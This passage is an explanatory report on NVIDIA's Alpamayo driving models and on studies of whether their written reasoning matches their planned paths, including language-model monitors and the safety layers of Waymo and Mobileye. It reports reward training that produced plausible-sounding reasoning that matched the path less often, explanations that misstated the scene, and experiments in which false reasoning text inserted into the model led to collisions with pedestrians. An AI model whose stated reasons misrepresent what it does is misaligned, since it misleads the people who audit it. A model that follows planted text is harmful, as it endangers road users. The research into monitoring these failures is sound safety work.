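On a workstation graphics card, NVIDIA measured 99 milliseconds for a complete answer with about 40 tokens of reasoning, and 29 milliseconds for an answer without reasoning. In the Wisconsin van, the ten-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5 took 1.3 seconds even when it ran alone, so the 99 milliseconds probably come from one of the much smaller versions in the paper. The paper reports that a test car drove through city traffic without human intervention, but gives no distance or number of trips.

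### Training the model to give reasons

According to *Alpamayo-R1*, the explanations in earlier driving datasets were often vague ("be cautious"), cited irrelevant facts such as sunny weather, or referred to events that had not happened yet. NVIDIA therefore built Chain of Causation, a dataset of 700,000 video segments with explanations in a fixed form.

Each explanation contains at most one decision about speed and one about steering, followed by the causes. The decisions come from a closed list that includes yielding, following the car ahead and changing lane. For a sudden reaction, the labelled moment is usually half a second before the car starts to respond, and the causes must be visible in the two seconds before that moment. For example, an explanation for braking behind a queue should mention the stopped car ahead but not the red light further on.

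Models such as GPT-5 generated most of the labels, and people produced a smaller share. GPT-5's input also included the six seconds after the chosen moment, so that it could identify the driver's decision. The labels are reconstructions, because neither GPT-5 nor the human labellers had access to the driver's actual reasons.

### What reinforcement learning was meant to improve

After learning to imitate these examples, the model still had several faults. For example, it could name causes that were not in the scene, or write that the car would stop and then pull away while planning a path that kept it stopped. NVIDIA therefore added reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to the same scene and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

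The reward has three parts. A second language model grades the reasoning from 0 to 5 against the reference explanation. A rule-based program gives 1 if the manoeuvre in the text matches the planned path and 0 if not. A trajectory term favours paths close to the human driver's and penalises collisions and jerky motion. The table shows NVIDIA's results for a version with half a billion parameters, using the trajectory the model ranked most likely.

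| Training | Average error (m) | Reasoning grade | Text matches path | Close encounters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9 |
| With reasoning reward | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8 |
| With consistency reward as well | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2 |
| With safety reward as well | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7 |

Rewarding only the reasoning produced better-sounding text that matched the path less often. The consistency reward corrected this but did little for safety. Most of the drop in close encounters came with the explicit safety reward.

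Later models can also be trained in closed loop with the AlpaGym tool. In an example configuration from NVIDIA, the reward assigns +1 to progress, −10 to a collision and −5 to leaving the road. Training therefore balances collisions against progress, much as an MPC balances the terms of its cost function. A high penalty makes collisions rarer, but the reward applies only during training and cannot stop the car from following a dangerous path afterwards.

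### Three generations and two measures

NVIDIA's fact sheet *LLM Info* (2026) states that the company renamed Alpamayo-R1 to Alpamayo 1 in January 2026. Version 1.5 followed in March with a newer VLM. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5* (2026) lists reinforcement learning, route guidance and support for different numbers of cameras among that version's features. Alpamayo 2 Super, released on 4 August, has a 32-billion-parameter VLM and a 2.3-billion-parameter action expert. It accepts images from all around the car and can also label recordings for training other models. All figures below come from NVIDIA.

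| | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 2 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 10 billion | 34 billion |
| Training video (hours) | 80,000 | 80,000 | about 115,000 |
| Open-loop error (m) | 1.22 | 0.916 | 0.911 |
| AlpaSim score | 0.73 | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 1.50 ± 0.13 |

To calculate the open-loop error, the software compares six trajectories that the model proposes for a recorded moment with the human driver's path. The error is the smallest of the six average distances from that path over 6.4 seconds. For 2 Super, it was 0.911 metres over 1,434 difficult samples. The other five trajectories don't affect the result, however dangerous they are, but a car has to choose one of the six. In the table on reinforcement learning, the small model's most likely trajectory was about two metres off, although the best of six was less than one metre off in the paper's open-loop tests.

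The AlpaSim score comes from closed-loop simulation. AlpaSim reconstructs recorded drives in 3D, so it can show the model what its cameras would see if the car left the recorded path. *Alpamayo-R1* defines the score as the average distance in kilometres between incidents. An incident is leaving the drivable area or coming too close to another road user. Each run lasts about 20 seconds and ends at the first incident.

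Alpamayo 2 Super scored 1.50 ± 0.13 on 913 scenes. If the 2025 definition still applies, that is one incident every 1.5 km, or every two and a half minutes at 36 km/h. Many incidents may be near misses, and the rate on ordinary roads could be very different. In its fact sheet, NVIDIA now describes the score as a composite that has no published external definition and is useful for comparing Alpamayo models with each other. Elsewhere, NVIDIA reports a score of 0.81 for an Alpamayo model on 910 scenes but doesn't say which version it tested.

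In the 2025 paper's simulation, other road users also followed their recorded paths and did not react to the ego vehicle. The team excluded incidents in which the ego vehicle was more than four metres from its recorded path, to avoid errors caused by poor image reconstruction. This could have removed some of the worst failures from the count. NVIDIA has since released simulated traffic that reacts.

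The closed-loop test revealed collisions and close encounters that the open-loop measures miss, according to a summary marked as AI-generated in NVIDIA's technical post on 2 Super. The post does not specify how many of the incidents were collisions.

*Alpamayo distillation* reports an outside developer's unreviewed results from a small test of the original Alpamayo 1.5 and a compressed version. Both passed 24 of 32 AlpaSim scenes. The original had at-fault collisions in three scenes, and the compressed version had them in four.

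The largest improvement came between versions 1 and 1.5, which have the same number of parameters. 2 Super has more than three times as many, but it reduced the open-loop error by only five millimetres, and its range of results in AlpaSim overlaps with that of 1.5. Changes in training and inputs therefore seem to have helped more than the increase in size.

### How much the written reasoning helped

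The fairest test of the reasoning compares versions of the same model that differ only in what they learn to write. *Alpamayo-R1* reports such a comparison for a model with half a billion parameters. The table gives the error, in metres, of the best of six predicted trajectories over about six seconds.

| What the model produces | Ordinary scenes | Difficult scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only | 0.834 | 0.994 |
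| Basic manoeuvres and trajectory | 0.821 | 0.928 |
| Full reasoning and trajectory | 0.794 | 0.868 |

Reasoning reduced the error by 5% in ordinary scenes and 13% in difficult ones. About half of the gain in difficult scenes came from naming basic manoeuvres, such as braking gently or steering left, without giving causes.

Information about the route helped more than reasoning did. In ordinary scenes, giving the trajectory-only model the route cut its error by 14%, from 0.971 to 0.834 metres.

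The team compared the trajectory-only model with the reasoning model in closed loop on 75 difficult scenes. The car left the road in 17% of scenes with the trajectory-only model and 11% with the reasoning model, a difference of between four and five scenes. Close encounters fell from 4 ± 3% to 3 ± 2%, a difference of less than one scene. The overall AlpaSim score rose from 0.38 to 0.50.

The score for at-fault incidents hardly changed, at 0.86 without reasoning and 0.87 with it. These values are hard to interpret because they do not fit the paper's definition. The at-fault score still counts every departure from the road, so excluding all close encounters could raise the first model's score of 0.38 only to about 0.47.

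### KE:SAI's small policy without language

In November 2026, the research group KE:SAI reported that the driving policy in its *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) scored higher on AlpaSim than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5. The policy has 68 million parameters, about 1/150 as many as either Alpamayo model, and writes no reasoning. It takes in the current front-camera image, another from one second earlier, and the car's speed. It can also receive target points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the route. KE:SAI trained it on about 1,800 hours of public driving data in under a day on eight graphics processors.

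The recipe is designed to prevent two shortcuts. In recorded driving, the current speed is usually a good guess for the speed over the next few seconds, so a model can learn to hold its speed and brake too late when the car ahead slows down. A model can also learn to steer towards the target points even when one lies off the road.

KE:SAI therefore trains in three stages. The network first learns to recognise the road and other road users. It then learns to plan with the car's speed as an input, and it receives target points only in the last stage. Even then, the software drops each point with a probability of 91%, so about 75% of the examples (0.91³) contain none, and the policy has to rely on sensor data.

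The result shows that a model can beat Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim without language reasoning or billions of parameters. That weakens the case for running a large reasoning model in the car for everyday driving. The comparison does not show how much reasoning helped Alpamayo, because the two systems differ in almost everything else. KE:SAI's training data included about seven hours of AlpaSim's training scenes. If its policy also received target points during the test, they may have given it an advantage, since route information helped Alpamayo-R1 more than reasoning did. The claim does not cover Alpamayo 2 Super.

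KE:SAI also helps run the benchmark. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) lists KE:SAI and NVIDIA as hosts of a public competition. In October the organisers corrected an error that had wrongly failed some runs, then re-evaluated the existing entries. Scores from different software versions may therefore not be comparable. However, KE:SAI has published its code, data sources and trained model, so other groups can repeat the whole experiment. NVIDIA has released Alpamayo's weights but not the full training data.

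An average score is also a poor test of how well a model handles the rare situations that designers wanted language models for. Suppose 100 of 913 scenes end in an incident, and nine of those involve a police officer's gesture or a handwritten sign that only a reasoning model understands. Preventing all nine would raise 2 Super's score of 1.50 by about 10%, or 0.15, which is barely more than its margin of ±0.13. A test of only such scenes would be more informative.

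Reasoning might also be more useful during training than while the car is driving. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* suggests using 2 Super as a teacher, whose outputs train a smaller model for the car. To test this, a team could train KE:SAI's policy with and without Alpamayo's labels and compare the two versions on the same scenes.

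### What runs in the Mercedes CLA

In the configuration NVIDIA measured, Alpamayo 2 Super used about 76 gigabytes of memory, more than the 64 gigabytes in DRIVE AGX Thor, the in-car computer intended for the smaller student models. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) describes the model as software for use in the cloud, and the NVIDIA fact sheet states that none of the published Alpamayo models is meant to run in a vehicle. In August 2026, the company expected the first production cars with student models around late 2026 or early 2027.

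The CLA uses a different product, NVIDIA DRIVE AV. According to NVIDIA's launch announcement, a learned end-to-end model does the core driving, and a conventional safety stack runs in parallel for redundancy and guardrails. The announcement does not mention Alpamayo. Kani, who heads NVIDIA's automotive business, describes the same two stacks in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*. Kani says that using Alpamayo models with the conventional stack would add a layer of protection, but does not say that the CLA already does this.

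NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further on stage. According to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*, he said that the company's full driving stack includes Alpamayo, conventional driving software and a "policy and safety evaluator", and that NVIDIA and Mercedes had built the entire stack together. NVIDIA's written announcement does not support the conclusion that Alpamayo drives the CLA, although a listener could easily have drawn it from his remarks.

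Fakti.bg's *Mercedes launches MB.Drive Assist Pro in Germany*, a report on Mercedes's October 2026 announcement, lists "Alpamayo Stack" software among the parts of the company's city driving system. The report does not identify the model in the car. The system may include one of NVIDIA's first student models, since the German trial planned for the end of 2026 would fit NVIDIA's date for them. However, its computer is rated at 254 trillion operations per second, whereas NVIDIA rates Thor at up to 2,000 trillion (in a less precise number format).

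MB.Drive Assist Pro is a Level 2 system, which means it steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road at all times and remains responsible. UA.News' *Mercedes-Benz to launch urban driver assistance system in 2027*, citing The Verge, adds that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel in cities.

Reports differ on how far the launch has progressed. UA.News reports that an early-access programme in California is due in December 2026 and the launch in 2027, whereas La Rocco, in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin*, wrote in October that the system had already started in China and North America. In Germany, selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich are due to receive it at the end of 2026. dpa-AFX, in *Mercedes-Benz Introduces MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO To Make City Driving Easier From 2027* (2026), reports that general orders are due in the first half of 2027.

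### How the safety stack might overrule the planner

Two parallel stacks need an arbiter to decide which one controls the car. Huang's "policy and safety evaluator" appears to be that arbiter, but neither NVIDIA's launch announcement nor Kani's article explains how it decides. The safety system's name, "Halos", does not clarify this either. Turing Post points out that it can mean NVIDIA's whole safety programme, including chips, tools and inspections, or just the conventional guardrails beside the learned planner.

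The arbiter's rule determines what the second stack can guarantee. If the conventional stack can veto any trajectory that fails its check, it is a shield. If the arbiter chooses the trajectory with the better score, a dangerous one may win because it makes more progress, as happened with RSS in the AutoAgent0 tests. If the arbiter switches to the conventional stack only when the learned planner is uncertain, it misses the planner's confident errors.

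Kani cites two outside checks, the CLA's award as the best performer of 2025 in Euro NCAP's crash and driver-assistance tests and a safety assessment of DRIVE AV by the inspection company TÜV Rheinland. Kani gives no figures for how often the conventional stack catches a dangerous trajectory or how often it brakes unnecessarily. A safety argument based on the two stacks would need both figures.

The system still relied on the driver in a test drive described in Jalopnik's *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*. A journalist drove an electric Mercedes GLC through San Francisco for about an hour and had to intervene twice. One time, the car stopped in the middle of the street for a stop sign that did not exist. A collision check would not necessarily prevent that, because a stationary car can pass the check. The other time, the car tried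 to use the oncoming lane to overtake a stopped bus, with too little room to pull back in before the junction. The journalist steered out of the situation, so the drive does not show whether the safety stack would have stopped the car in time.

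## Whether the stated reasoning matches the planned path

Alpamayo writes a reason with each trajectory. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, NVIDIA, 2026) argues that engineers can question, audit and trust a model that states its reasons in ways they cannot with a black box. An explanation deserves that trust only if it describes the scene correctly and the car then does what it describes. An investigator reading it after a crash would also need to know whether the reasoning led to the path, because Alpamayo's path can also depend directly on the images.

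### A third of the explanations were unreliable

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum of the University of Virginia collected 150 pairs of explanation and trajectory from Alpamayo 1.5, which they ran in AlpaSim. They first judged each explanation without looking at the trajectory. It counted as reliable if it passed three tests:

- Grounding: the camera images support every fact that the explanation uses to justify the manoeuvre. "Stop because the light is red" requires a visibly red light.
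- Safety: the manoeuvre would not make a collision unavoidable, endanger others, take the car off the road or break a safety-related traffic law.
- Coherence: the facts plausibly justify the manoeuvre. Moving into a merging vehicle's lane, for example, does not follow from the aim of yielding to it.

One hundred explanations passed and 50 failed. Of the failures, 43 contained a claim that the scene did not support, seven proposed an unsafe manoeuvre and six were incoherent (six of the 50 failed two tests). One of Alpamayo's explanations gave a vehicle directly ahead as the reason for keeping a distance, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Another proposed moving left to overtake despite an oncoming car.

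Explanations were most often reliable for routine driving, with 61 of 75 reliable for keeping the lane and 40 of 52 for following another vehicle. Only 16 of 42 were reliable for lane changes, and three of ten for accelerating to overtake. Lane changes and overtaking depend on lane layout and gap size, which are harder to read from the images than a red light. A trustworthy explanation would also be most useful for these manoeuvres.

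The failure rate of one in three does not apply to ordinary driving, because unusual situations are overrepresented in the sample. Yu and colleagues chose scenes to cover 40 categories, then favoured runs with kinds of decision they had not yet collected. The labels also rest largely on one person's judgement. After a joint trial on 20 pairs, one annotator labelled the rest and a second checked only ten of them. The two agreed on reliability in nine of the ten, and in all ten on whether the path matched the explanation and whether the path was safe. By the formula for clean records, ten agreements out of ten are consistent with a disagreement rate of up to 26%.

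### Why a curve can look like a lane change

If the model's explanation is reliable, software can use it as a specification and check whether the planned path carries out the stated manoeuvre. Human labellers judged that 74 of the 100 paths matched the explanation and 26 did not. Mismatches include staying in lane when the explanation specifies a lane change, or only slowing down when it specifies a full stop.

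Automating this comparison is difficult because Alpamayo's waypoints are relative to the car's position and heading at the start of the plan. In these coordinates, a car that follows a bend moves sideways even if it stays exactly in the middle of its lane. After a distance s on a bend of radius R, the sideways shift is approximately

$$y\approx\frac{s^2}{2R}.$$

At 10 m/s, a car covers 64 metres during a 6.4-second plan. On a gentle bend with a radius of 600 metres, it ends up 3.4 metres to the side of its original heading, about the width of a lane. A monitor that receives only the waypoints can therefore mistake the bend for a lane change.

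The lane-aware monitor measures the path against the road. It uses a detailed map to list the routes the car could follow from its starting point, then picks the one closest to the trajectory:

$$\text{route}=\arg\min_{j}\sum_{k}e_{k,j}^{2}.$$

Here e is the sideways distance of waypoint k from the centre of the lane on route j. The software gives the explanation, the raw waypoints and the distances from the chosen route to a judge, usually a language model. The judge scores how well the explanation matches the waypoints on a scale of 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

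In one example, Alpamayo's stated reasoning called for a nudge to the left because a rubbish bin was sticking into the lane. The planned path matched this, moving the car 1.5 metres to the left within the lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. Because the lane curved right, the path still ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, which looked like the opposite manoeuvre in the raw waypoints. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the monitor raised a false alarm when it had only those waypoints, but accepted the reasoning and path as consistent when it also had the lane distances.

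The method may miss mismatches at forks, because the software picks whichever route best fits the path. If the model's stated plan was to bear left but the path went right, the path would still appear well centred in its lane. The judge could detect the mismatch only from the change in heading, which it also receives.

Yu and colleagues measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall R, the share of mismatches that the monitor catches:

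$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A judge that raised an alarm on all 100 pairs would score 0.41. The table gives the results for four judges, with false alarms counted out of the 74 matching pairs.

| Judge | F1, waypoints only | F1, lane-aware | False alarms, waypoints only / lane-aware | Median time, lane-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58 | 0.71 | 28 / 16 | 30.5 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 0.78 | 16 / 7 | 3.75 s |
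| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 15 / 4 | not measured |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 28 / 22 | 0.10 s |

The lane distances helped every judge, mainly by preventing false alarms. The small Qwen model with lane distances did better than Opus 5.5 without them. Some of the gain may come from the instructions and examples, which the team also adapted to the lane data. Only Jev, which returns probabilities without generating text, came close to judging ten plans a second, and it was the least accurate.

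Some errors remained because the judges interpreted words too literally. Qwen, for example, rejected a "stop" because the car was still moving at a few centimetres per second. The judges also had no data on other vehicles, so they had to infer from the car's own speed whether it was keeping its distance.

A simpler monitor, which matched 200 stock phrases to labels for the car's movements, scored 0.38, worse than raising an alarm every time. The team had reconstructed it from *Alpamayo-R1*'s description of the program used for the consistency reward. The original may work better, but if it makes similar mistakes, training has sometimes rewarded reasoning that didn't match the planned path and penalised reasoning that did.

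### Mismatches as a warning of danger

The annotators also judged whether each path would create a hazard if the car followed it. For the 100 reliable explanations, they found:

| | Unsafe path | Safe path |
|---|---|---|
| Path does not match explanation | 7 | 19 |
| Path matches explanation | 2 | 72 |

Paths that did not match the stated reasoning were unsafe in 27% of cases, compared with 3% for paths that did. If mismatch and safety were unrelated, only about one in a thousand such samples would have seven or more mismatches among the nine unsafe paths. The link is therefore probably real in this benchmark, although one person supplied most of the labels for both mismatch and safety.

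A mismatch between reasoning and path is much less useful as an alarm. A perfect detector of mismatches would raise 26 alarms, 19 of them on safe paths, and would miss two of the nine unsafe paths. The lane-aware monitor with Opus 5.5 comes close to this, catching seven unsafe paths and raising 18 alarms on safe ones. A better judge would hardly improve the result, because most mismatches are harmless. That many false alarms would rule out emergency braking as a response, but engineers could use the alarms to select plans for later review.

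With Qwen as the judge, waiting for a second alarm in a row raised the share of mismatch alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%. Unlike the calibrated monitors, none of these versions has a bound on the share of dangerous paths it misses.

The test also excluded the 50 unreliable explanations, which accounted for eight more unsafe paths. A consistency check used on the road would encounter explanations like these. If Alpamayo wrongly describes the lane ahead as clear and plans a path to match, the check will not detect the error.

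To find more dangerous cases, Yu and colleagues searched runs from 117 hazardous or unusual scenes and kept 15 pairs with a reliable explanation and an unsafe path. Ten were mismatches, so a perfect mismatch detector would have missed a third of these unsafe paths. The second annotator confirmed the explanation as reliable in only 13 of the 19 candidate pairs, so the near-perfect agreement on an earlier set of ten pairs may have been too favourable.

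Two safety monitors that ignore the explanation did worse on the main benchmark. One raised an alarm whenever another road user was inside the area the car could reach within two seconds. It caught four of the nine unsafe paths and raised 33 false alarms. The researchers call these monitors simple reference points and did not test a verifier such as SanDRA's, which would check the danger directly.

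### Whether changing the text changes the path

A path can match its explanation without being a result of it. A red light might cause a model to brake and, separately, to generate text stating that it will brake. To find out whether the text affects the path, researchers have to change the text while keeping everything else the same.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), working at Uber AV Labs with the CARLA simulator, substituted their own text for the driving models' stated reasoning and recorded how the planned path changed. As a control, they put each model's original text back in the same way, which changed nothing in any of 24 open-loop experiments.

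Inserting text about a car ahead into Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning on an empty road shortened the distance the model planned to cover in the next two seconds by an average of 0.39 metres. An instruction to accelerate lengthened the distance by 0.08 metres. With the text about a car inserted throughout a simulated drive, the vehicle covered 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it did with the model's own reasoning. Alpamayo 1.5 therefore responds to the meaning of the text.

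By contrast, ORION, a driving VLA trained on data from CARLA, responded to the text of an explanation but not to its meaning. Nguyen and colleagues took an explanation that had made ORION brake and used it at every step of another drive, which shortened the planned distance by an average of 0.44 metres. Putting the words in random order had almost the same effect (0.43 metres), and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect (0.85 metres).

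ORION's stated intentions usually matched its speed commands better than Alpamayo's did. When the car was close to a crossing pedestrian, the two agreed 92% of the time for ORION and 47% for Alpamayo 1.5. Some of Alpamayo's apparent mismatches arose because its text still included a plan to slow down when the car was already crawling. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that ORION's text and path respond separately to the same images. A consistency monitor could still be useful for such a model, since a disagreement between the two outputs suggests that at least one is wrong. But an investigator could not use the text to determine why the car braked.

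The team then placed real obstacles on the simulated road and told Alpamayo 1.5 that the road was clear and it should accelerate. The model had always stopped when it used its own reasoning, but with the false text it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The false text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. Wrong reasoning can therefore cause a collision when the obstacle is hard to see. Misleading text in the scene can also redirect such models.

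Alpamayo was trained on real camera images, so the unfamiliar simulator probably weakened its vision and gave the text more influence. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the size of the effects as an upper bound. Fog or glare might weaken vision similarly on a real road, but the researchers did not test this.

A later test, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026), used recordings of real driving. The researchers reversed the decision in each model's text, for example from nudging left to nudging right, and subtracted the effect of rewording the text. Reversing the decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of 0.64 metres, compared with 3.28 metres when they blanked the cameras. For ORION, which they tested on a different dataset, reversing the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing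 the text.

Both studies find that the meaning of the reasoning text affects Alpamayo 1.5's path but hardly affects ORION's. In Manalu's test, however, even Alpamayo followed the changed text only weakly, and the end of its path moved by an average of 2.1 metres. For a car at 10 m/s, obeying a change from "stop" to "keep going" would put the end of its 6.4-second path about 47 metres further on, assuming it would otherwise have braked at 3 m/s². Many of the edits called for smaller changes, such as a nudge of a metre or two, so the average does not show how often the model ignored the new decision.

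Manalu and colleagues also report that Alpamayo 1.5 went to its stated side in only 71 of 155 cases, no better than chance. This figure is less reliable than it looks because they judged the side by the path's final sideways position, so a bend could reverse the result, as in the rubbish-bin example. Another model, AutoVLA, matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 cases on the same measure. Its left and right paths ended about seven metres apart, which suggests that many were turns at junctions, where a slight bend makes little difference.

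### When the camera image changes

Explanations should also change when the scene does. Manalu and colleagues edited the camera images to remove objects that the models had given as reasons. The new explanations no longer mentioned the missing objects, but the new path did not always follow the manoeuvre they described. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 first planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. With the object removed, its explanation changed to a nudge to the left, but its path stayed almost the same.

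Priyadershi and Frtunikj left the scene unchanged and degraded the images with noise, fog, darkness or glare. In almost 16,000 comparisons with Alpamayo R1, the earlier model, the explanation changed in about a third of cases. When it changed, the path differed from the original by an average of 21.8 metres, compared with 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. These figures combine the differences at all 64 waypoints, and if the difference were equal at every waypoint, it would be about 2.7 metres when the explanation changed and 0.5 metres when it didn't.

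Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest using a changed explanation as an alarm. It caught 65% of the large changes in the path and raised a false alarm in 10% of the other cases. But a change counted as unsafe once it reached 5 metres on the combined measure, and a change of that size, about 0.6 metres per waypoint, is often harmless. The alarm also needs a clean version of the same image for comparison, which a car in fog does not have. They propose comparing explanations from consecutive images instead, but have not tested this.

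The explanations did not reveal the problem, because the model described the lane ahead as clear with the same confidence whether the image was clean or badly degraded. In one case, noise turned an instruction to keep a distance from the vehicle directly ahead into a statement that nothing needed attention.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also found that the model's average error was 2.06 metres with written reasoning and 2.33 metres without it. This does not prove that the content helped, because some of the benefit may come from having any text at all. When Manalu and colleagues replaced Alpamayo R1's text with meaningless characters of the same length, the path moved only 0.03 metres more than it did after a paraphrase. Deleting the text moved it by 0.22 metres.

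### Training models to give faithful reasons

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. If a model faithfully attributes a lane change to a fallen tree, removing the tree should make it drive straight on. Replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" in its reasoning should also make the planned path turn right.

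They compared 200 answers from Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. The training often improved the path even when the explanation stayed the same or got worse, so better driving is not evidence of better reasoning. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *CausalDriveBench* by asking models which objects affect the car and what would happen if those objects changed. Across models, the share of correct answers did not correlate with the accuracy of the paths. However, the comparison included at most 13 models, so they could have detected only a fairly strong correlation.

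Foutter and colleagues then trained a driving model with an additional reward for consistency. A second model, Pinocchio, checked each answer for five kinds of consistency, including whether the scene description fitted the image and whether the path carried out the stated manoeuvre. On drives in Germany, 61% of answers were consistent on all five, compared with 43% after training on path accuracy alone. The average path error was slightly higher, at 4.32 metres compared with 4.17. Google's Gemini supplied the labels for training Pinocchio and also graded the results, so the driving model may partly have learned to produce answers that Gemini rates as consistent.

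To test rare dangers, the team used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model recognised the hazard and responded consistently 1.6 times as often as Alpamayo 1.5, but this was only about five scenes compared with three, too few to establish an advantage. In one scene, Alpamayo's stated plan was to yield to a cyclist, but it steered without slowing down.

Foutter and colleagues point out that even a perfectly consistent explanation can be a rationalisation, because the model may compute the path without using the text. Tests like those in *VLADriveBench* are needed to rule this out. But a model that does follow its text will also act on errors in it, as the collisions with pedestrians in that study show. Nguyen and colleagues therefore see a trade-off between explanations that reveal the cause of a decision and driving that withstands errors in the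 explanation. A verifier that checks the path against sensor data, without relying on the text, would reduce the danger from such errors and leave the explanation available to investigators.

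## Waymo and Mobileye: language models beside a checked planner, and the crash record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and Mobileye supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems to carmakers. Both companies use a vision-language model to interpret unusual scenes, and both describe a separate safety layer for the driving itself. Waymo has published its mileage, so outsiders can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. This comparison is far stronger evidence than the simulations and short trials behind the research designs.

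### Hints from Waymo's driving VLM

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a foundation model with three parts. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data into learned features and a list of objects. A driving VLM, trained using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on Waymo's own data, interprets the camera images. A world decoder uses both outputs to generate the car's trajectory and forecasts for other road users.

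Waymo's example for the VLM is a vehicle on fire. The lanes beside it may be clear, so a planner based only on free space would drive past. The VLM can add a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand after a collision, and calls the VLM's contributions "hints". According to a slide in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026), these hints reach the decoder as lists of numbers and as text, including rationales.

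In Waymo's system, as in AsyncDriver, training determines how much the trajectory depends on the language model. Waymo has published no limit on how far a wrong hint could change the trajectory.

Waymo considers VLMs too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness to drive alone. The full foundation model is also too large to run in a car, so Waymo uses large "teacher" models to train smaller "student" models that run on board. The onboard software has the same structure as the large model, which suggests that the cars carry a small VLM. Waymo does not disclose the size of this VLM, how often it produces a hint, how old a hint may be when the decoder uses it, or when the first such model went into service.

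### Waymo's validation layer

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that even the best models still hallucinate and that a car has no refresh button. Waymo therefore runs a separate onboard layer as a shield, which checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop".

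However, Waymo also describes this layer as AI-based, with techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Unlike SanDRA's verifier, which works from stated equations, a learned check has an error rate that must be measured. Waymo's layer may combine fixed rules with learned checks, for example limits on braking with a learned estimate of what a cyclist will do, but the company does not explain which parts are learned.

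It is also uncertain whether the layer is independent of the planner. Waymo lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the world decoder, which also generates the trajectory. If the check relies on the same object list as the planner, both will miss any object the list omits, as could happen in AutoAgent0 and BridgeDrive. A separate route from the sensors to the check would reduce this risk, and Waymo may have one.

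Waymo also has not published other details that would matter to an outside assessor: what the layer assumes about other road users, how many trajectories it rejects, how many of those rejections are unnecessary, and what the car does after a rejection.

### Mobileye's adviser

Mobileye gives its language model a less direct role in determining the trajectory. Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) describes a vision-language-semantic-action model (VLSA), which the company compares to an adult accompanying a young driver. The model gives the planner structured guidance about the scene but doesn't output steering commands or trajectories. A fast system with "formal safety layers", presumably including Mobileye's RSS rules, handles everything critical to safety.

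According to Mobileye, the slow system can run at a low rate because its decisions require reasoning about the whole scene but do not affect safety. This holds only when the fast system can recognise the danger without the language model. Suppose a police officer raises a hand to stop traffic for an ambulance that is still out of sight, and the VLSA misreads the gesture as a wave to proceed. The fast system would detect an empty junction and safe distances to every visible vehicle, so it would not intervene. The wrong advice would then affect safety, even though the language model does not control the car directly.

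A fixed format for the guidance lets engineers list every message the model could send and test the planner's response to each, including wrong ones. Mobileye has not published the format or the results of such tests. It also doesn't explain what the planner does when guidance is late, or whether the fast system can overrule guidance for reasons other than a likely collision.

The planner learns mostly in simulation, with simulated road users on maps of real roads. Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, says in TechTime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* that planning needs far more data than perception because a car's actions change what other road users do. He says the company can run a billion training hours overnight. Those hours may improve the planner, but they cannot serve as a safety record because they include only behaviour that the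 simulator can produce.

Mobileye's technology is in more than 230 million vehicles, mainly as driver assistance, which a person supervises. In January 2026, Mobileye and Volkswagen announced plans to start driverless service in the United States that year with the ID. Buzz van. The announcement includes no driverless mileage or crash rate.

### The IIHS comparison with human drivers

The best independent evidence on Waymo comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four urban areas from 2021 to 2024.

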